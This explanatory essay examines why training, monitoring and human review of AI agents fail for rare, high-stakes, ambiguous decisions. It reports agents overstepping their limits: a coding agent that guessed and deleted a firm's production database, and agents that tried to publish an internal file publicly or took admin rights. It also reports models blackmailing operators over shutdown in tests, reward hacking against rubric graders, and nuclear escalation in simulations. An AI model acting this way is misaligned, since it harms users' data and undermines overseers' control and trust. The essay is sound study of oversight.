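# Why AI oversight is weakest for rare, high-stakes, ambiguous decisions

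## Which decisions are rare, high-stakes and ambiguous, and what does overseeing them involve?

AI oversight is everything people do to make an AI system's decisions acceptable. Developers train and test the system before release. Once it is in use, automated monitors check its actions, and people review or veto some of them. All of this depends on feedback about which decisions turned out well. Everyday decisions provide plenty of feedback, but decisions that are rare, unclear at the time and seriously damaging if they go wrong provide very little.

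The matter has become practical with the spread of agents, AI systems that use tools to do things such as run code, send messages or move money. On April 24, 2026, the AI code editor Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working as an agent for PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings. On the user's machine, the agent had found an access token, a credential that lets a program act for a user. The token let it delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. Deleting the volume would do little harm if it served only staging, the copy of a system on which developers try things out, but would also erase customers' bookings if it held the live product's data.

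The agent sent the command. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* quotes its later explanation that it had "guessed" the deletion would stay within staging and had not read Railway's documentation. That single call removed the production database and its backups, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Information Age reported that the newest backup PocketOS could still recover was three months old. Tom's Hardware recounted that Railway at first indicated it could not restore the data, but later did. Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained on Railway's blog that its system had honoured the request as it would any other with a valid token.

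### The three properties

A rare consequential decision is infrequent, hard or impossible to undo if wrong, and unclear when it is made. Each property also occurs without the other two, and is then much easier to manage.

A rare task can still be easy to oversee. For example, an agent may have to convert a folder of documents from a discontinued file format only once in several years. It has little experience of the task, but the originals are kept, and anyone can open the new files to check whether the text survived. If the conversion fails, the agent can try again.

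Some decisions are high-stakes but neither rare nor ambiguous. Suppose an agent sends thousands of supplier payments a week, and the bank will not return a payment that went to the wrong account. Each mistake costs money, but an invoice either matches an order or does not, and after a month the firm has a long record in which to find faults. The size of a possible loss is separate from the chance of undoing it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator IMDA, lists both a field's tolerance for error and the reversibility of an agent's actions among the factors that affect the agent's risk. An action can be technically simple to reverse and still bind the firm, as when an agent enters into a contract.

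Ambiguity is the most common of the three properties, because people give agents their authority in ordinary language. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) contrasts this with traditional software, in which access rules define precisely what each user may do. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) measured how often reasonable people disagree about an instruction. Three computer science students read 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction and an agent's proposed action. For each one, they chose whether the agent should act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. All three agreed on 79 scenarios and split two to one on 70. On the other seven, each gave a different answer.

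Some of the scenarios paired an instruction with an action that went beyond it. In one, a user asks an agent to review tomorrow's calendar for conflicts and report back, and the agent proposes to move a meeting. Across the 12 scenarios of this type, the students' votes were split almost evenly, with 52.8% for going ahead. But calendar changes come up daily and take seconds to reverse. When an agent guesses wrong, its user corrects it, and after enough corrections the user's wishes become fairly clear.

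Each property has a remedy that depends on the other two being absent. Lack of experience matters less when mistakes do little harm. When mistakes would be serious, overseers can rely on a long record and a clear standard of correctness. When an instruction is unclear, frequent, harmless corrections gradually settle what it meant. A rare, high-stakes decision rules out all three remedies. It falls well outside the "low-stakes" setting described by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which no single decision or small group of decisions matters much.

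Firms already sort agents' work by risk, though seldom by rarity, stakes and ambiguity together. IMDA describes how Dayos, an enterprise automation company, scored each type of internal IT request on how severe an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles the lowest-risk 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. It needs an engineer's approval before acting on the next 30%, and it does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and production deployments. The scheme does not consider how often a type of request occurs or how clear it is. It also depends on recognising the type when the ticket arrives.

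That can be hard, because a consequential decision may appear halfway through a routine job. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives two examples from inside the company. In one, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, so the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In the other, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. An automated check stopped both actions. Someone sorting the original requests by type would have had little reason to mark either as dangerous.

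### The four activities of oversight

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system's behaviour. Oversight in the wider sense starts earlier, with training.

Training adjusts a model to repeat behaviour that a person or an automated grader scored well, and it requires many scored examples. Where real examples are scarce, developers can write their own. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes training its model Claude in ambiguous scenarios and rewarding it for pausing instead of assuming. How well this works depends on how closely the invented situations resemble the ones the agent later meets, and on whether the developer knew when pausing was right. Anthropic notes that an agent that stops at every question is not much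 use either.

Testing requires situations to put the system in and a standard for telling good responses from bad ones, and both are scarce for rare, consequential decisions. Developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance. Mitchell and colleagues add that testing behaviour over many steps costs substantially more than testing single responses. The standard can also vary with the person who sets it. In Pochampally's benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5's measured agreement with a human annotator shifted by up to 25.3 percentage points depending on which of the three student annotators served as the reference.

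A monitor is an automated system that reads an agent's actions as it works and flags or blocks some of them. The check that stopped the two actions at Anthropic is a monitor. It looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and it switches back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The people who build a monitor need examples of harmful and harmless actions to set the threshold for an alarm. Afterwards, someone has to determine which alarms were real and, much harder, which harmful actions the monitor missed.

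Human review can come at almost any point, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists setting the goal, approving a plan, confirming a transaction, watching a stream of actions, stepping in, inspecting the result and investigating an incident. The timing matters a great deal when an action is irreversible. The same paper points out that if the agent asks after it has already acted, the person has been notified but has no control. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) similarly concludes that review after the fact does not satisfy European legal duties where irreversible outcomes would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and that someone must be able to intervene in real time.

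Reviewing takes attention, and reviewers improve only if they find out when they were wrong. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users about failures drawn from Reddit posts on AI agents. Users considered the failures they rated as more severe harder to notice, and those who had never encountered a given failure thought it harder to notice than those who had. The study did not measure how often users actually caught failures. If their opinions are right, reviewers learn the least from the worst failures because they are less likely to notice them.

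The shortage affects decisions about oversight itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human checks to the risk and reversibility of an action, and relaxing approval requirements once performance data show that an agent is reliable. This is sensible for frequent actions, but they make up most of an agent's record, so a firm can gather thousands of successes without learning much about the few decisions for which approval mattered most.

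### Error rates and a running example

Four terms describe how well a monitor or human reviewer separates harmful actions from harmless ones. Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful. It flags 18 of the harmful actions and mistakenly flags 49 of the 980 harmless ones.

| Term | Meaning | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How common harmful actions are before any alarm | 20 of 1,000, or 2% |
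| False positive rate | Share of harmless actions that the monitor wrongly flags | 49 of 980, or 5% |
| False negative rate | Share of harmful actions that the monitor misses | 2 of 20, or 10% |
| Precision | Share of alarms that are real | 18 of 67, or about 27% |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that a monitor flags, but people often confuse it with the share of alarms that are false. This monitor wrongly flags only one harmless action in 20, yet almost three of every four alarms are false because harmless actions are far more common than harmful ones. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on this base rate as well as on the quality of the monitor.

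Rare consequential decisions have a base rate far below 2%. Suppose a firm's agents take 1,000,000 actions a year, including 100 rare consequential decisions, and get 5 of those decisions wrong. These numbers are invented. One action in 10,000 is then a rare consequential decision, and one in 200,000 is a mistaken one. The firm faces a rare consequential decision about twice a week and makes a serious mistake about once every ten weeks.

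An overall success rate would barely reflect the problem. If every other action went well, the agents would be right 99.9995% of the time, and still 99.99% of the time if they got all 100 of the consequential decisions wrong.

### How often agents act irreversibly

The most detailed public figures on real use come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Researchers at the company sampled 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent, from customer traffic to its models, and used Claude to classify them. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible. About 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

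People were less involved in difficult tasks. A person appeared to take part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic says this is likely because approving each step becomes impractical as steps multiply, and because experienced users, who may bring the harder tasks, tend to give agents more freedom. Agents partly made up for this by asking for clarification. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments.

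The 0.8% figure is a poor estimate of the share of decisions that are both rare and consequential. At that rate, the firm in the running example would take 8,000 irreversible actions a year, 80 times its 100 rare consequential decisions. Much of the gap arises because "irreversible" includes emails to customers, most of which do no harm. The study also judged each call separately, so it could miss a damaging sequence of steps that each looked harmless. The headline figures also don't show how many of the irreversible actions involved a person, which would be the most useful thing to know.

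The data on safeguards and human involvement are also limited to one provider in late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic's staff checked the labels by hand and found that Claude had sometimes marked a human as involved when none was, so the company treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. But a customer might review an agent's work later in a process that Anthropic cannot see. The researchers also could not distinguish real actions from simulated ones, and they suspect that many of the riskiest were security tests.

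Later figures point to agents with more power to act. For the UK AI Security Institute study *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools from many developers. Tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. Most of them are for medium-stakes work, such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions were growing fast. Stein estimated use from downloads, which do not show whether an agent ever called the tool.

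Human approval has become a weaker check than the February numbers might suggest. Anthropic reported that by August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of the permission requests they saw, and 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips these requests. A high approval rate is natural because most requests concern safe commands, but it also fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. On August 14, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions, replacing step-by-step approval. It still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

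## Why does training on feedback work less well for rare decisions?

In training on feedback, a model takes an action, and a person or an automated grader scores it. The training program calculates how a small change to each of the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, would have changed the chance of that action. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly to make the action more likely if it scored well, or less likely if it scored badly. This process repeats many thousands of times.

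Each score shifts the model's parameters only slightly because any one score may be a fluke. Over many rounds, the flukes roughly cancel out, while a recurring lesson, such as checking a file before overwriting it, pushes the parameters the same way each time. A kind of decision that makes up one in 10,000 scored actions supplies roughly one ten-thousandth of the total push, unless developers give it extra weight. How the model handles that decision then depends mostly on what carries over from other situations.

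### When a system can afford to learn from its mistakes

Training on feedback corrects a mistake only after the system has made it. Christiano's low-stakes setting describes when that delay is acceptable. Developers keep collecting the decisions the system actually makes and retraining it on them. When circumstances change, the system may do badly for a while, but it adapts. If a few bad decisions can't do much harm, this period does little damage, and developers don't have to anticipate the difficult cases. The setting also assumes that AI systems cannot corrupt their own training or seize resources faster than retraining can correct them.

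Christiano expresses this as a bound on how much worse the system does, in total, than one that always acts as its overseers would want. The loss should be at most of the order of

ρk√T

Here ρ is the largest loss that one decision can cause, and T is the number of decisions. The feedback latency, k, is the number of decisions the system makes before developers can use the results of earlier ones to correct it. The loss from a decision includes everything that follows from it, assuming that the system handles all later decisions well. A mistake that someone can easily undo therefore counts as a small loss, even if it looks alarming at the time, while an irreversible one counts in full.

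The square root comes from the mathematics of online learning, which studies learners that act and adjust in turn. Let D be the distance between the starting parameters and the best fixed ones, G the steepest slope of the loss, and η the size of each adjustment. A standard result limits the excess loss over T rounds to D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2. The first term reflects loss from adjusting slowly, and the second reflects loss from overreacting to each round. Their sum is smallest when η is D/(G√T), which gives a limit of DG√T. Doubling the number of decisions then raises the limit on total excess loss by only about 41%, so the limit on the average per decision falls.

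If every decision went as badly as possible, the total loss would be ρT. Dividing the bound by ρT gives k/√T, the share of that total that the system might lose while learning. The figures below ignore constant factors.

| Number of decisions (T) | Feedback latency (k) | Possible loss, as a share of what is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 1 | 10% |
| 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 10 | 100% |

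The firm in the running example faces 100 rare consequential decisions a year, or about two a week. If it learned the result of each one before the next, the bound would be 10% of what is at stake. If harm took five weeks to appear, k would be about 10 and the bound would be the entire amount at stake, which is no protection. Late labels also make online training work less well, as *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* points out.

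Counting the firm's routine actions does not help. With T at 1,000,000 and k at 1, the bound is 1,000 times the loss from the worst single decision. Only 100 decisions can cause a loss near that size, so the bound is ten times the worst possible total loss. A latency of one is also unrealistic when the agents take about 2,700 actions a day.

Part of Christiano's argument is heuristic. The square-root result holds for convex losses, which are bowl-shaped, so moving downhill leads towards the lowest point. The losses of neural networks don't have this shape. Christiano answers that if training cannot find the best parameters, this limits the ideal system as well as the real one, so the real system should be compared with the best model that training could find. He expected something like the bound to hold by that standard, and thought the experiments he knew of broadly fitted the theory. The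 argument also assumes that each decision's value can be measured perfectly. In practice, some results take years to appear, and people may disagree about which decision was right.

Low-stakes decisions can also be unsafe. Christiano warned that thousands of small steps could make things worse if people did not understand what any of them did. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Christiano said he expected the world to "gradually drift off the rails" if alignment failed. He compared humanity to a rich person who keeps giving instructions and can never find out why nothing happens. Frequent retraining cannot correct this kind of harm if graders see nothing wrong with the individual actions.

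### How little a large sample contains

Suppose the firm pays people to label 20,000 of its agents' actions, chosen at random. One action in 10,000 is a consequential decision, so the sample will contain about two of them, with a 14% chance of containing none. The chance that it includes at least one of the year's five serious mistakes is about 10%. Labelling all 1,000,000 actions would still produce only 100 of these decisions, five of them mistakes.

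Machine learning researchers call such lopsided data class imbalance, and it can slow learning even when rare examples exist. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of adjusting a model's parameters. Plain gradient descent, which moves each parameter in proportion to the slope of the loss, improved models more slowly on infrequent words than on frequent ones. The same pattern appeared in image models and simple linear models. Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter, was much less affected. Slow learning from rare examples is therefore partly due to the training method, and developers can reduce it by choosing a different one.

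They can also repeat the rare examples. If the firm copied its two consequential decisions 10,000 times each, the copies would have about as much weight as the rest of the sample. But the model would still have been trained on only two situations, and it might memorise their details.

*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that people could often judge an AI's action if they spent long enough on it, but they don't have time to do this for every action. If larger models learn more from each example, a better use of the money may be to label far fewer actions and spend much more on judging each one carefully. A firm could probably afford to investigate 100 decisions a year thoroughly, but it would first have to find them among the million, which is difficult when a dangerous step appears in the middle of a routine request.

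### The outcomes nobody sees

An investigation can usually reveal only the outcome of the option someone chose. If a reviewer stops an agent from deleting a storage volume, the firm may never learn whether the deletion would have been harmless. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this problem with bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases them. The released defendants are not a random sample, and the judge may have chosen them for reasons missing from the data.

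*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty at a company that made very small loans. If a loan officer approved an application that the AI would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right, but if the officer refused one that the AI would have approved, there was no loan and so no record. The AI's performance on its own could therefore be estimated only as a range, whose width is proportional to the share of applications that the officer refused and the AI would have approved.

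For rare, consequential decisions, the range of possible results without review can be very wide. Suppose the firm's agents propose an irreversible action in all 100 cases. Reviewers block 30 of them, and five of the remaining 70 turn out badly. Had the agents acted alone, anywhere from 5 to 35 actions could have turned out badly, and training data drawn from the 70 approved actions cannot show where in that range the number would have fallen.

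Statisticians have several ways to narrow the range, but most need many decisions. Lakkaraju and colleagues used a method called contraction, which relies on differences between judges. It starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released and has the algorithm detain the riskiest until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. It then compares how many of the remaining defendants failed to appear with how many of those released by the stricter judge did. D'Amour discusses randomised trials in which some people decide with an AI's advice and others without it. These trials can measure the difference the advice makes, but they still give only a range for the AI acting alone. A firm that makes 100 varied decisions a year would have about 50 in each group.

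Adjusting the data afterwards also has limits. The exact estimates in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) require "strict overlap", meaning that every kind of case must have some chance of being observed. If reviewers always block a certain kind of action, there are no similar cases to estimate its result from. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova found in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything the experts knew. They proposed using experts' decisions to fill the gaps where experts consistently agree, but this helps little with decisions on which experts disagree.

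The most direct solution is to try the rejected option occasionally. A lender can approve a few random applications it would normally refuse and absorb the losses. Christiano's formal argument similarly assumes that the system sometimes acts at random, so developers can estimate the value of options it would not otherwise choose. But it would be unreasonable to test whether reviewers were too cautious by taking an action as damaging as deleting a production database.

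### Manufacturing the missing cases

Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, made an early attempt to train on invented rare cases. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to block any sentence from a story-writing model in which a character was injured. An injury stood in for a catastrophe. Contractors looked for sentences describing injuries that the classifier accepted, and the researchers added these to its training data. This took three rounds, first with examples written by hand, then with automatic paraphrases, and finally with a tool that suggested words likely to fool the classifier.

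After the adversarial training, the average time needed to find a new failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. But on about 100,000 ordinary story excerpts, the classifier missed two of the 2,447 that described injuries, both before and after the training. It missed so few because its threshold was very strict, which also made it reject about a quarter of the harmless excerpts. Those rejections did little harm in this case, because the story-writing model could always produce another sentence.

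Later in 2022, Redwood Research concluded that the project had fallen well short of its aim. A researcher had needed only about 40 minutes to write an extremely violent example that the classifier rated 0.10% likely to involve injury. Redwood suspected that the classifier had largely learned to recognise telltale signs of the contractors' examples. It also listed project-specific faults, including small models and too many borderline examples, and did not take the result as evidence that the method could never work. The task was easier in one respect than most rare, consequential decisions, because ordinary people could usually tell whether a sentence described an injury.

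Since then, language models have made it easy to invent situations in bulk, and this clearly works for teaching skills. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) trained a model with reinforcement learning, or training by reward, only on synthetic tasks for agents. The model improved substantially on separate benchmarks, whereas training only on coding and search did not produce the same gains. Results are more mixed for teaching a model when to hold back.

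### What carries over to new dilemmas

The most detailed evidence comes from attempts to stop models from blackmailing people in fictional tests. In these tests, an agent learns that its operators plan to shut it down and has compromising information about one of them. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attributed blackmail by Anthropic's Claude 4 models largely to a gap in their safety training. Nearly all of that training used ordinary chats without tools. It was enough for chat, but the good behaviour did not reliably carry over to agents. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites a similar finding by other researchers that standard training on human feedback aligned a misaligned model in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

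Kutasov and colleagues first generated thousands of scenarios that resembled the tests, each giving the model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not take the unethical option reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also included the ethical reasons for that choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data.

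In another set of examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. These scenarios looked quite unlike the tests, but 3 million tokens of them (tokens are the words and parts of words that a model reads) worked as well as 85 million tokens of imitation tests. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Training only on imitations of the test had lowered the test score without improving held-out audits, so it made the remaining problems harder to detect.

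These results support the idea that principles can carry over to situations missing from the training data, but the outcome depends heavily on the answers that developers supply. The researchers had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values and character it wants the model to have. Without that step, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. Inventing a dilemma is easy, but the training works only if someone has already worked out what a good response to it looks like.

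In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) make the strongest case for generalisation. They built synthetic conversations that tested traits such as honesty and openness to correction under pressure or uncertainty, and mixed a small amount of them into otherwise standard reinforcement learning. Compared with a model trained with the same amount of computation, theirs did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, including tests of deception and harmful behaviour by agents. Training on health conversations alone improved behaviour in other fields, and training without health and science conversations still improved the model's answers on health.

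An earlier OpenAI experiment, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), had much less success. Researchers trained one model on 230,000 synthetic documents about AI systems that faced dilemmas and chose well. A second model read about systems that chose badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three then learned to reason and write code. On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the first model chose best and the second worst. On tests of the models as agents, their average results did not differ significantly.

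The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., 2026), which had found that such material improved smaller models. Stories about well-behaved AI in mostly low-stakes settings helped less, and the paper suggested that the leap to high-stakes scenarios might be too difficult for models with 6.9 billion parameters. But Kutasov and colleagues found that fictional stories unrelated to blackmail did help when combined with documents about Claude's constitution, and together they cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The experiments used different models, documents and later training, so it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) offers one clue. It found that two models that had read about different specifications of how they should behave could adopt different values after identical final training.

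Synthetic training can also leave problems that ordinary checks miss. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used invented documents to implant a belief meant to stop misbehaviour from spreading once a model learned to cheat for reward. Behavioural tests suggested that the model had absorbed the belief, but the misbehaviour spread anyway. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) trained a model on synthetic records of agents' actions and found that removing the harmful actions did not make the data safe. Even harmless records affected the model differently depending on which AI had written them. A developer who reads every synthetic example and finds nothing wrong may therefore still train an unwanted tendency into the model.

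A model that handles known dilemmas better may still fail in new ones. After Anthropic had greatly reduced blackmail in the original tests, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for other failures in simulated high-stakes work. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* reports several, across newer models from different companies. The researchers designed the search to find failures, so it gives no estimate of how common they are in real use.

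### When the stakes rise beyond the training

Good behaviour in ordinary cases can break down for a simple mathematical reason. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an agent that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. One version of the agent gives each aim a fixed weight and compares the resulting scores. Its chance of choosing the task is 1/(1 + e^(r − s)), where s is the task's score and r is the rule's.

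Suppose r is 5. The agent breaks the rule about 2% of the time when the task scores 1, half the time when it scores 5, and more than 99% of the time when it scores 10. The agent's weights never change, but a valuable enough task outweighs the rule. Such an agent could look dependable through thousands of everyday decisions and then fail when the task became unusually important.

Another version learns from experience how often people reward each choice in each kind of situation. With enough experience, it settles on the trade-offs that people reward. Later training that rewards only task completion can undo this, and it takes fewer rounds to do so when the agent has had less experience with people's judgments. Rare decisions provide little of that experience. The model is idealised, and Brennan and colleagues tested it only on small neural networks, so their work shows a way that training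 can fail but not how often large models fail that way.

Developers can also give the agent a fixed prohibition instead of relying on what it learns. This can prevent a violation that would end a deployment, and later training cannot weaken the prohibition. But training cannot correct a mistaken prohibition either, so the approach works best when people can confidently specify the right conduct in advance.

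## What does ambiguity add to the problem?

Even if a firm found all 100 of its rare consequential decisions and investigated each one, someone would still have to judge which were right. These judgments, or labels, are already scarce because the decisions are rare, and ambiguity makes them less reliable. The damage depends on what is unclear, which may be the facts, the values at stake or the agent's authority to act.

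### Facts, values and authority

Some decisions are ambiguous because facts are missing. The PocketOS agent could have checked what its deletion would affect, but some facts can't be known in advance, such as whether a supplier will go bankrupt next month. In both cases, the person who later labels the decision usually knows more than the agent did. If the label relies on that extra knowledge, training rewards or penalises the agent for luck. To judge the decision fairly, a reviewer needs good records of what the agent knew and what it could have found out.

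People can also agree on every fact and still disagree about what matters most. Suppose a hospital has one intensive care bed left and must choose between the patient most likely to survive and the one who has waited longest. Training data often keep only the majority's answer, so a two-to-one vote looks the same as a unanimous one. In Pochampally's benchmark, this practice would hide a disagreement in almost half of the scenarios. Hiring more annotators would give a more precise measure of the split, but would not show which side was right.

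Sometimes an action is ambiguous because nobody has decided whether the agent is allowed to take it. The Anthropic agent that chose an administrator's role for a read-only billing task might have finished the job without causing harm if an automated check had not stopped it. A grader who looked only at the result would then have scored it well, and training on that score would have made the agent more likely to exceed its permission again. The correct label has to come from someone entitled to give permission, who may never have considered the question. If the reviewer asks that person only after the action, the answer may depend on the outcome.

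### How little one outcome reveals

Waiting to see what happens does not fully avoid these difficulties, because a single result is weak evidence of whether a decision was good. Both good and poor decisions can turn out well or badly.

Suppose an agent follows either a good policy, which succeeds in 95% of decisions, or a poor one, which succeeds in 80%, and an observer initially considers them equally likely. After one success, the odds in favour of the good policy are 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19 to 1, which raises its probability from 50% to only 54%. A failure carries more information, because it shifts the odds towards the poor policy by a factor of four, but it doesn't prove that the policy is poor, since the good policy also fails in 5% of decisions.

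When decisions are independent, these factors multiply, so their logarithms add up. If the agent really follows the good policy, each decision adds an average of

0.95 × ln(0.95/0.80) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.20) ≈ 0.094

to the logarithm of the odds. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or about 3.0, so reaching them takes about 32 decisions on average. The firm in the running example could get there in about four months if all its rare consequential decisions were alike. If they fell into ten unrelated kinds, with ten decisions of each kind a year, it would need more than three years. By then, it would probably have replaced the model.

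This calculation assumes that everyone can tell a success from a failure. If reviewers sometimes label outcomes wrongly, the two policies look more alike, and the observer needs many more decisions to tell them apart.

| Outcomes labelled wrongly | Apparent success rate, good policy | Apparent success rate, poor policy | Average decisions needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 80% | 32 |
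| 10% | 86% | 74% | 70 |
| 20% | 77% | 68% | 152 |

The table assumes that the errors are random and that the observer knows how common they are. If reviewers consistently prefer the wrong option, collecting more labels only makes the observer more confident in a mistake.

People nevertheless often judge a decision by a single outcome, a tendency called outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician went ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had the same information both times. Across all the matched pairs, students rated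 the successful version higher 44% of the time and the failed version higher 9% of the time.

Twenty students is a small sample, and some of them remembered and repeated their earlier ratings. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The effect was larger, roughly 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations, and it also appeared among people who said outcomes should not count.

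Outcomes sometimes deserve weight. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result can reasonably make a reviewer suspect that the decision-maker knew of a danger the reviewer doesn't know about. Results can also correct someone's estimate of the risk, but only over a series of similar decisions. If graders judged the bypass operation by results alone, they would approve of 92 out of 100 identical decisions and condemn the other eight. Training could average out that luck over thousands of cases, but when there are only one or two, the label may depend on luck, and the reviewer seldom learns what would have happened under the rejected option.

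### When a model learns to satisfy its grader

*Oversight*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, uses the term "fuzzy tasks" for work with no clear, objective test of success, such as writing a good summary. Developers often train models on such tasks with a rubric, a list of criteria for each question. A second AI model checks which criteria a response meets, and the weighted share of criteria met becomes the reward. The rubric makes the standard explicit, but the model being trained can earn a higher reward by exploiting the grader's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking.

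Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this problem on medical and science questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model with a cheap grader, GPT-4o-mini, and had three stronger models check its verdicts. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit, which looked like new progress, and measured the share that all three stronger models rejected. During training, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions.

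The grader made ordinary mistakes. It accepted responses that met only half of a two-part requirement, credited claims that a response had only implied, or accepted a passage on the right topic that never made the required point. A stronger grader made far fewer of these errors, and the rejected share did not rise, staying between 15% and 28%.

Even the stronger grader did not ensure better answers. Judges who applied the rubric preferred the trained model's responses, while judges who compared overall quality without it preferred the original model's. Training had made the responses more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubric left out part of what makes an answer good, so applying it more carefully could not solve the problem.

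*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split between graders. On a medical benchmark, the training grader's score for the model rose to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then fell. As a remedy, the researchers ignored a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so the model could not rely on any one of them. On science questions, dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. The score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the remedy.

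Both studies use stronger AI judges as the reference, but those judges can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues answer that a fixed bias could not make one judge's score fall while the other's rises. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their panel matched human graders about as well as human graders typically match each other. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by planting known biases in the grader, so researchers know in advance what the model might exploit.

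All of this work relied on many questions. Mahmoud and colleagues used 300 test questions in each field to track the grader's errors. A developer with only a few rare, high-stakes decisions could see the reward rise but have too few cases to discover that the decisions were getting worse.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Decisions about using nuclear weapons are an extreme example, because there are almost no real outcomes to learn from. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said people will stay in control of such decisions, but AI models may still shape the advice leaders receive. Researchers therefore study the models in simulations.

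*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. It tested five language models, with ten runs in each of three scenarios. In each run, one model controlled eight fictional nations for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and in ways the researchers could not predict. GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training, chose nuclear strikes about 7% of the time. The rate was about 0.2% or less for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched a nuclear strike.

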